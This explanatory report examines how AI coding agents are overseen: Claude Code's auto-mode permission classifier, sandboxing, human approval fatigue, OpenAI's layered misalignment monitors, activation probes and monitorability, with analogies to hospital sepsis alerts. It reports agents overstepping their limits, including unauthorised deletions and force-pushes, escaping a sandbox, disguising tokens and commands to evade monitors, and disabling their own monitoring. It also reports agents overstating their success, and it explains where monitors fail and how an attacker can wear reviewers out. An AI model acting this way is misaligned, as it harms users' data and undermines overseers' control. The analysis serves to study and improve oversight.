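Of 10,000 harmless actions, the first check would flag 850, and the second would clear all but 40 of those, or about 95%. The second check also clears about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first one flagged, since the share caught falls from 93.4% to 83%. It can't lower the miss rate, because it reviews only actions that the first one flagged.

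The sample of 52 is too small to estimate the miss rate precisely. The observed rate of 17% corresponds to about nine cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. The classifier might do better or worse on those, and the interval doesn't account for that uncertainty.

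### Mistaking a vague instruction for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had authorised it. In one example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes). The agent decides to force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history and can destroy other people's work. The request is related to this action but doesn't authorise it. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier and the classifier treated that as standing permission. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix outweighed its benefits.

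Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, designed a test of this weakness. They wrote 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files, and varied how clearly the requests were worded, how many items they covered and how much was at stake. Each request authorised changes to certain items, while very similar items belonged to somebody else or were still in use. The agent made 253 changes in total.

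| | Changes | Unauthorised changes missed | Authorised changes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the classifier checked | 160 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits, which skip the classifier | 93 | 100% | 0% |
| All changes | 253 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

Auto mode has a gap in how it handles file edits. It allows edits inside the project folder because a developer can reverse them later, which makes sense for program code but much less for a file that controls live jobs or storage. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored object, it often opened the file that listed the objects and removed the entry there.

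The 81% miss rate depends heavily on tasks that involved deleting stored files, which accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. Without those tasks, the rate would be 64%. Vaguer wording had no clear effect, since the classifier missed 81% of unauthorised changes after the most explicit requests, 88% after the vaguest, and a lower percentage after those in between.

The classifier was somewhat better at catching changes when a request covered many items than when it named only one, although differences between the tasks explain part of this. Ji and colleagues suspect that it reacts to the size of an operation without checking whether the user is entitled to change each item. To check this, it would often need the results of earlier actions, which it doesn't receive in auto mode.

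Ji and colleagues stress that their figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side. The tasks were artificial, and the results are for the April 2026 version. The test identifies weaknesses in the classifier but doesn't measure how often ordinary users encounter them.

### Commands that hide their effects

A command can also be dangerous without looking dangerous. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a standard command that deletes old build files and recompiles a program. A separate file determines what it deletes, so the same command removes only temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another. A classifier that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

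Wu and colleagues built an alternative called Caper. It takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace and runs the command there with the network disconnected. Caper then gives an AI model a short report of what the command did, including which files changed and whether it tried to connect to the internet. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot.

In a comparison inside Claude Code, auto mode's own classifier and Caper used the same agent and the same judging model. Of 682 tasks with a built-in hazard, 14.8% ended in harm with the classifier and 10.0% with Caper. Of 102 tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, 62.7% ended in harm with the classifier and 6.9% with Caper.

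Neither the agent nor the judging model came from Anthropic, so these results reflect auto mode's design rather than the product customers use. With no approval system, 19.7% of the 682 tasks ended in harm. That run took place outside Claude Code, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference between 19.7% and 14.8%.

Another experiment shows why a stricter classifier would not solve the problem. It paired each of the 102 hidden-harm tasks with a task that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

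| What the judging model saw | Tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The model could tell harmful commands from harmless ones when it was given their observed effects. Without that information, it could prevent most of the harm only by also blocking most of the harmless commands. A human reviewer who sees only the command would presumably have the same difficulty, no matter how much time the prompt allowed.

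Caper can't undo anything that leaves the workspace, so it has to disconnect or simulate the network. A malicious program might also detect the trial run and behave well until it ends, a possibility Wu and colleagues did not test.

### A dangerous command in front of 1,053 testers

Whether a 17% miss rate is good enough depends on how well people judge the same commands. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was a substantial improvement for users who had switched all checks off, but arguably worse for those who carefully reviewed every action. In August it published an experiment on how carefully people review actions.

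A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. The researchers gave the same commands to the classifier.

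The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that 800 commands were blocked only by the classifier and 6 only by the testers. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

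If either the classifier or the tester could stop a command, they would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier alone. Adding the human vote would raise the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but people would have to answer every prompt in 1,053 sessions.

Testers blocked 13.6% of all the commands. If their mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they blocked six. Commands that got past the classifier were apparently also harder for people to recognise.

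The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who approve quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the later group may have contained more careless testers from the start.

Fatigue can't be the whole problem in any case. Even early in a session, testers approved about five dangerous commands out of six.

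### What the experiment leaves open

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The difference between 143 and 937 is too large to be due to chance, but the choice of commands and setting could have affected it.

The testers had less at stake than real users because they weren't working on their own code and couldn't lose their data or their job by approving a command. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Each tester also saw a dangerous command within one session, while a developer might go weeks without seeing one and have even less reason to expect it.

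The announcement gives no false alarm rate for the experiment, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false alarm rate Anthropic reported in March makes it unlikely that auto mode blocks everything, but that figure comes from an earlier version and from use by Anthropic's own employees.

The planted commands were clearly dangerous, but the classifier usually misses actions because it misjudges what the user meant. The experiment couldn't show the advantage people have in judging this. A developer who typed "clean up the PR" knows whether that included overwriting the shared history. The testers had little such knowledge because they were doing assigned work in an unfamiliar environment.

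The experiment also compared the classifier with people who saw no risk scores or warnings. If the testers had seen warnings on the 937 commands the classifier flagged, they would probably have blocked many more than 137 of them. They might also have approved the other 116 with even less thought, because those commands would have had no warning.

A randomised trial of a different task suggests that an AI system's opinion can strongly influence people. In Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, 50 experienced analysts studied data with an AI agent and made a policy recommendation. For each of several decisions, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On the analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's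 arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Neither option was wrong in that trial, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake. But reviewers who followed a classifier as closely would add little to it, because they would block what it flagged and approve what it passed. They might still believe they had decided for themselves.

### Real sessions and deliberate attacks

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It had an AI model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, judging how much harm each one did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

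Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real work and consequences. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for riskier projects, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of serious harm across all use.

To test the classifier on deliberate attacks, Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Better information helped, as it had in the experiments with Caper, and the miss rate across the seen and unseen attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the unseen attacks, the improved classifier caught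 about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

Prompt injection is a harder case because an attacker can keep trying. A company commissioned by Anthropic tried 72 attacks ten times each and reported no successes against three Claude models in auto mode. But the attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, and a real attacker could tune them against the current one. Weeks later, an outside researcher got past auto mode in small trials, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

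Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, objected from the start that an AI-based check can give different answers to the same question (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, March 2026). He preferred a sandbox, an isolated environment with fixed limits on the files and network connections an agent can use. If those limits block access to a customer database, the agent can't delete it, even if the classifier approves the deletion.

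In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, written after the August results, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. He doubted that any version could stop an attack in which the agent follows an apparently ordinary software package's instructions to run a second, malicious package.

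Sandboxes also have drawbacks. Anthropic notes that users have to configure a sandbox for each new ability they give the agent, and that many tasks need network access. Even within the access a task needs, something still has to distinguish the actions the user wanted from the others, so the two approaches work better together than alone.

### Which actions to review by hand

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. By December, *Choose a permission mode* listed it as the starting mode for all interactive terminal sessions in the latest version of Claude Code. The company still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. In March, it had called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" for such changes.

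Some customers follow a similar rule, keeping control of actions that would be hard to undo or that affect other people. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, includes three examples. An engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to checking each action by hand when he works on production systems. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer uses auto mode for all his coding but reads Claude's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails or messages to other people.

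The experiment casts some doubt on this advice, because people caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Switching auto mode off for a whole session brings back prompts for most actions, including routine ones, which recreates the conditions in which the testers did badly. Claude Code also lets users write rules that always require human approval for particular tools, even in auto mode. A developer could use these rules for the production database and leave the rest to the classifier, so that prompts would be rare enough to notice.

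Showing fewer prompts would probably not be enough, because the testers approved many dangerous commands early in their sessions. Users reject plans far more often, so the prompt could also be made more like a plan by stating what the action is for and what it will change. If the agent wrote that description, it could mislead the person just as it might mislead the classifier. A report of observed effects, like Caper's, would be safer because the person would see what the command had done, such as removing three tables from a copy of the database.

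## OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents: choosing what people review

OpenAI has an AI model monitor its employees' coding agents. The model reads the record of an agent's work and picks out cases for people to review, whereas Claude Code's classifier checks an action before it runs. OpenAI described its monitor in March 2026 in *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with what the user or the company intended.

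### What the monitor read and reported

The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most capable models at the time. It received everything the agent had seen and done, including the agent's written reasoning, which Anthropic hides from auto mode's classifier. This gave OpenAI's monitor more evidence but also exposed it to the agent's justifications for its actions.

The monitor sorted suspicious behaviour into categories and graded its severity. The system sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. An agent can do a lot in that time, so this kind of review can limit damage but often can't prevent it.

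By March, OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of records. About 1,000 had triggered a moderate-severity alert, and none had triggered one of the highest severity. Agents had disguised commands to get them past monitors, called other copies of the model to get around restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had found no sabotage, sandbagging or scheming (secretly pursuing goals of their own). It concluded that its agents were too eager to work around restrictions to finish a task, and it saw no sign of motives beyond the task.

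The monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. At that rate, it would leave out 10,000 of every ten million records. The uncovered traffic came mainly from custom or local setups, which may be riskier than standard ones.

### What the alert counts cannot show

A thousand alerts in ten million records would be an alert rate of one in 10,000. The rate of misbehaviour could be higher or lower. Nobody knows how many of the millions of records without an alert contain misbehaviour.

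The absence of top-grade alerts has the same limitation. If there were N severe cases and the monitor missed each one independently with probability m, then

P(no severe alerts) = mᴺ

With five severe cases and a miss rate of 50%, the chance of seeing no alert is about 3%, so seeing none would be fairly good evidence that there weren't five such cases. But if all five used a method that the monitor can't recognise, the chance of seeing no alert is 100%. The formula is therefore reassuring only about kinds of harm that the monitor is known to catch.

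OpenAI had one outside comparison for the monitor, the cases that employees had reported on their own. The monitor had flagged all of these, and others that employees had not reported. This is encouraging, but employees mostly report what they happen to notice, which is probably the more obvious misbehaviour. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of reports. If employees had reported ten cases, a monitor that misses a quarter of such cases would still have had about a 6% chance of catching all ten.

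Readers of the announcement also asked why OpenAI would trust its latest model to report on itself. A member of the monitoring team replied that the most capable models currently make the best monitors, and that several monitors, including older models, read each record. The agents' usual problem was an obsession with finishing the task, which a monitor has little reason to cover up. This answer is reasonable for the misbehaviour OpenAI had found, but weaker for scheming, which it had not found, because a scheming model might also protect its copies when monitoring them.

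*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found much higher rates in other coding agents. It used AI judges to review 8,600 real transcripts, some from a public collection called SWE-chat. In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, the judges found a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. In 1.8%, they found an agent seriously overstating its success, for example by declaring unfinished work done.

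That 1.9% is about 190 times one in 10,000. The agents, the users and the definition of "severe" all differ, so the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI's monitor missed most cases. At such low rates, false alarms by the judges could also account for much of the 1.9%. But the gap shows how much a published rate can depend on the judge's criteria and threshold.

### Incidents after March

OpenAI soon had evidence of failures that it had not anticipated in its earlier checks. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model built to work on its own for long periods. In one test, the model was told to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up at that point. This one spent an hour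 looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the results publicly.

In another case, the model disguised a login token to get it past a security scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole session as it happens. It can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The user knows what the task was supposed to involve, but a safety team reading the record may not.

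To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it ran. A reviewer who graded actions by what they could have done, rather than by what happened, might have rated it more severe.

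The 99.9% figure covered only internal coding traffic, while the Hugging Face attack in July started from a cybersecurity test. In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It had not monitored every training run or every use of a model with tools.

In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing ordinary engineering work had sometimes weakened their own monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". Zorz's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that neither of the two cases received the top severity grade, the only one that alerts the security team immediately, and that nothing stopped either run automatically.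 OpenAI has since told its automated reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring.

### A chain of monitors

In the monitoring system OpenAI introduced in August, small classifiers check the model's activations at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four automated layers before the human response: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

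OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An incident could therefore continue for about an hour even if everyone met their targets. An advantage of this rule is that a tired or confused reviewer can't let the work continue by failing to decide.

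A chain like this raises fewer false alarms but misses more dangerous actions. Suppose each layer passes on 90% of the dangerous actions it receives and 10% of the harmless ones, and the layers make independent mistakes. At the hypothetical company with 10 dangerous actions among 100,000 a day, the results would be as follows.

| Layers before a person | Dangerous actions that reach the person | Harmless actions that reach the person |
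|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | about 10,000 |
| 2 | 8.1 | about 1,000 |
| 3 | 7.3 | about 100 |
| 4 | 6.6 | about 10 |

With four layers, a person could read every alert carefully, and about 40% of the alerts would be real. But nobody would see a third of the dangerous actions. If later layers miss the same kinds of actions as the first, they will lose fewer additional cases, but they won't recover the ones the first layer missed.

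OpenAI estimates that the extra monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not pass this cost on to customers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, use by employees and release to the public. Models now train without internet access, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. For research jobs, a separate mechanism can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This makes the response much faster once somebody decides to act, but that decision still depends on a monitor detecting the problem.

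OpenAI also offers monitoring to companies that build on its models. Its documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that the monitor may flag an action only after it is complete, and that stopping a request doesn't undo what the agent has already done. *Misalignment monitoring* also says that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

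### Testing the monitor

OpenAI now tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has testers try to defeat the monitors (red-teaming). The audits are the most useful addition to the March evidence because they can reveal problems that nobody has already found or thought to simulate.

An outside check would be stronger evidence than OpenAI's own figures. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) of Apollo Research propose that independent evaluators work inside an AI company and test specific claims about its monitoring. Three of these claims are that monitors cover every internal use of AI, that they would detect an agent running outside the company's control, and that the monitors themselves are trustworthy. OpenAI's March figures addressed the first claim for coding agents but gave little information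 about the other two. Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

OpenAI wants to be able to make a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a risk is acceptably low, before it continues a major training run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By December, *How we measure alignment* (2026), also from OpenAI, treated monitoring as one of three sources of evidence, alongside fixed tests and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

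### Risk scores from activations

The probes in the first layer are cheap because they reuse numbers that the model has already computed. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)))

The a's are the activations, and the w's and b are numbers learned from labelled examples. With 10,000 activations, a probe needs about 10,000 multiplications per token. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about ten million times as many, so checking every token with a probe adds almost no computation.

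But checking every token creates its own base-rate problem. If a probe wrongly flagged one token in a million, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 63% of harmless million-token records. Neighbouring tokens tend to produce similar activations, so real mistakes would cluster and affect fewer records. Even so, a probe for long sessions needs either a very low false alarm rate or a second layer that can dismiss its mistakes with little extra work.

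Google DeepMind has also developed probes for practical use, which Kramár and colleagues (2026) tested on requests for help with cyberattacks. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, which reviews this work alongside a similar project, probes offer a good balance between cost and resistance to attack and have become a practical part of deployed safety systems. But existing jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method DeepMind tried.

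Both projects concern people who misuse a model. They do not test whether a model might learn during training to keep its activations from setting off a probe. OpenAI's first layer has to detect misbehaviour by the agent itself, so DeepMind's results are only indirect evidence that this layer will work. Labelled examples of such misbehaviour are also harder to obtain, because a developer can write thousands of requests for help with a cyberattack but has few real examples of an agent acting against its instructions.

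### Whether agents are becoming harder to monitor

A monitor that works well today may work less well on the next model. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

In May 2026, the institute warned that the foundations of AI oversight would probably erode unless developers acted. Since then, it has used its pre-release tests of leading models to track the properties that monitoring relies on. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2 December 2026) that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

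OpenAI's March monitor relied heavily on agents' written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect what drives their behaviour. Penalising a model during training for reasoning that looks bad can make this worse, because the model may learn to leave that reasoning out while behaving the same way. OpenAI therefore tries not to grade reasoning during training, but it disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally done so for several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant. It found no clear loss of monitorability in those models, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

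When monitorability weakens, trends in alerts also become hard to interpret. Suppose agents misbehave 1,250 times a month and the monitor misses 20% of cases, so it raises 1,000 real alerts. If it raises only 500 the next month, the agents may have misbehaved half as often, or they may have misbehaved just as often while the miss rate rose to 60%. To distinguish the two, a developer has to measure the miss rate again for each new model.

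### How many alerts a person should get

A developer worried about missing dangerous actions could lower the threshold and send people more cases. Turan (2026) uses a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* to argue that, beyond some point, lowering the threshold further lets more dangerous actions through, because each review leaves the reviewer with less attention for the next.

In Turan's model, an AI scorer gives each action a risk from 0 to 100. Actions below the threshold run automatically, and the rest go to one reviewer. On the nth review, the chance that the reviewer recognises a dangerous action is

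reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional review. Reliability falls to 50% at the 50th review and 20% at the 65th, then stays at 20%.

Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which should have required approval or been blocked, and looked for the escalation rate at which the fewest dangerous actions got through.

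| Capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating one more action gives the reviewer a chance to catch it if it is dangerous, but makes the reviewer more likely to make mistakes on later actions. Suppose the reviewer's reliability has fallen to 60% and ten dangerous actions are still to come before it reaches its minimum. One extra review lowers the chance of catching each of those ten by two percentage points, so the expected loss is 0.2 catches. The extra action is worth reviewing only if it has at least a one-in-three chance of being dangerous, since 60% of one third is 0.2.

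In this model, an attacker can also wear out the reviewer. If the attacker hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones, and the scorer escalates 88% of harmless actions, the reviewer sees 44 harmless actions first. That is 19 more than the reviewer's capacity of 25, so the chance of a mistake on the malicious action is about 40%. If the scorer escalates only 26% of harmless actions, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts to make mistakes.

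These results come from a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve and no human participants, and Turan presents them as simulation results. Any model in which attention falls fast enough will produce a best escalation rate below 100%, so the table illustrates the idea but does not confirm it. The figures also depend on the order of the actions. If the 83 dangerous ones had been evenly spread, escalating everything at a capacity of 25 would have let through about 52%, not 57%.

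Assuming that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake is generous, because testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most dangerous commands even early in a session. Turan also deliberately chose many difficult actions, and two thirds of the set were dangerous. At the hypothetical company, where one action in 10,000 is dangerous, escalating 64% of actions would mean 64,000 reviews a day.

Within the model, a better scorer would help surprisingly little. A perfect one would escalate only the 83 dangerous actions, but that is still far more than one reviewer with a capacity of 25 can handle, and 37% would get through. Five fresh reviewers who took 25 actions each would catch everything without any scorer. The main problem is therefore too few reviewers when dangerous actions are this common. In most real work they are rare, and no company could hire enough reviewers to read everything, so the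 quality of the scorer matters much more.

OpenAI's March figures suggest the opposite problem from the one Turan describes. Even at half an hour each, reviewing 1,000 alerts would take one person about three months of full-time work, which a small team could easily manage. OpenAI might have learned more by also having people read some of the records the monitor rated less serious.

### Reviewers who disagree about what is risky

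Choosing a threshold assumes that people agree on which actions are dangerous. Turan tested this by giving the 125 actions to an AI model playing three reviewers: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules. They sorted the actions into safe, needing approval and forbidden. Their overall agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. (Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two judges.)

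The cautious and strict reviewers agreed fairly well, at 0.71, but the pragmatic one agreed with them at only 0.42 and 0.47. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. If a scorer flagged exactly the 80 actions that the cautious reviewer considered risky, that reviewer would count no false alarms, but the pragmatic one would count at least 42. The scorer's precision would then be at most 48% by the pragmatic reviewer's judgments.

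Turan instructed the three simulated reviewers to differ in temperament, so some of their disagreement was built in. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these did. The labels used to measure the scorer were also Turan's judgements alone, and the simulated reviewers' majority verdict matched them 74% of the time. The error rates in the fatigue model therefore depend partly on Turan's tolerance for risk.

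A case from OpenAI's March announcement shows that people can disagree about how to interpret text they can all read. An automated script kept asking an agent for the time, and after hundreds of requests the agent answered with instructions to delete login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt to manipulate whoever was asking. Some readers thought the agent was trying to make the requests stop, and one asked why that wouldn't count as serious.

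Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as whether the instructions could have worked, and more evidence might settle them. Others are about how much risk to accept, and a company can settle those only by making a rule, for example that installing new software always needs approval. A written rule gives the scorer a consistent standard to learn and reviewers a common one to apply, but a scorer that follows it perfectly may still miss harm that the people who wrote it did not foresee.

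## Hospital and child-welfare risk scores: what people do with a number

Reviewers of AI agents seldom find out whether their decisions were right. Hospitals and child-welfare agencies have used risk scores for years, and they can often compare both the score and the response to it with what happened later.

### A sepsis alert that lagged behind the clinicians

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Patients who get antibiotics and fluids promptly are less likely to die, but the early signs are often ambiguous. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which offers a model that recalculates each patient's sepsis score every 15 minutes.

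*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared these scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The counts below are calculated from its published totals.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

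The model missed 67% of cases and falsely flagged 17% of stays without one. It flagged 18% of all stays, and 12% of those alerts were correct. Most of the correct alerts were of little use, because all but 183 of those patients had already received timely antibiotics. At best, about one alert in 38 could have sped up treatment.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains why Epic's model looked more accurate than it was. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Michigan researchers found an AUROC of 0.63 when they excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened.

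An AI monitor's test score could be inflated in the same way. If a developer tests the monitor on transcripts that include the user's angry reaction to a deleted file, it can score well by detecting that reaction. But in use, the monitor has to act before the file is deleted, when there is no reaction to detect.

The same model performed very differently at other hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, its AUROC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

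### A better model with many false alarms

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

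| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. At Michigan, its false alarm rate was the same 17% as in the 2021 study, but it caught 60% of cases instead of 33%. Precision, the share of alerts that were correct, rose only from 12% to 13% because sepsis was less common in the newer data, so nurses who judged the model by its alerts would hardly have noticed the improvement. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

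Alert thresholds differ between sites, so a score means little away from the site where it was calibrated. A score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan or Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth.

Precision was much lower for sepsis that was about to begin. Staff would have had to handle 24 to 69 alerts to find one case that developed within four hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but wouldn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

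The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and at Michigan this excluded 30% of sepsis cases from the test. Wong and colleagues also counted sepsis only where clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a case that nobody recognised or treated was not counted as a miss. They did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

### What prompt confirmation of an alert can show

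An accurate alert helps only if someone responds to it. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that users of most such systems respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts. Clinicians evaluated almost 90% of the alerts from TREWS, Bayesian Health's sepsis alert system, and more than half of those within an hour.

Adams and colleagues studied TREWS in 2022. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the main analysis covered 6,877 sepsis patients it had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for recorded differences between the patients, mortality was 18.7% lower in relative terms when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did so in that time.

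All these patients had an alert, so the comparison is between fast and slow responses, not between hospitals with and without TREWS. Clinicians also determined which group each patient was in by how quickly they responded. Suppose that confirming an alert has no effect, that 10% of patients with straightforward sepsis and 20% of those with complicated sepsis die, and that clinicians recognise straightforward cases faster. The fast-response group would then have a lower death rate because it would contain more of the straightforward cases.

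| | Straightforward cases | Complicated cases | All patients | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within three hours | 700 (70 deaths) | 400 (80 deaths) | 1,100 (150 deaths) | 13.6% |
| Not confirmed in time | 300 (30 deaths) | 600 (120 deaths) | 900 (150 deaths) | 16.7% |

Mortality is 18% lower in the first row, although the response saved nobody. Statistical adjustment removes this effect only if the medical records capture what makes a case complicated. The bias could also run the other way. If clinicians hurry to the sickest patients, the true benefit would be larger than the study suggests. A randomised trial assigns alerts by chance, so such differences between patients tend to even out.

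The US Food and Drug Administration nevertheless cleared TREWS based on this study, according to Medical Device Network. MedCity News (2026) lists Cleveland Clinic and Johns Hopkins among the users of TREWS.

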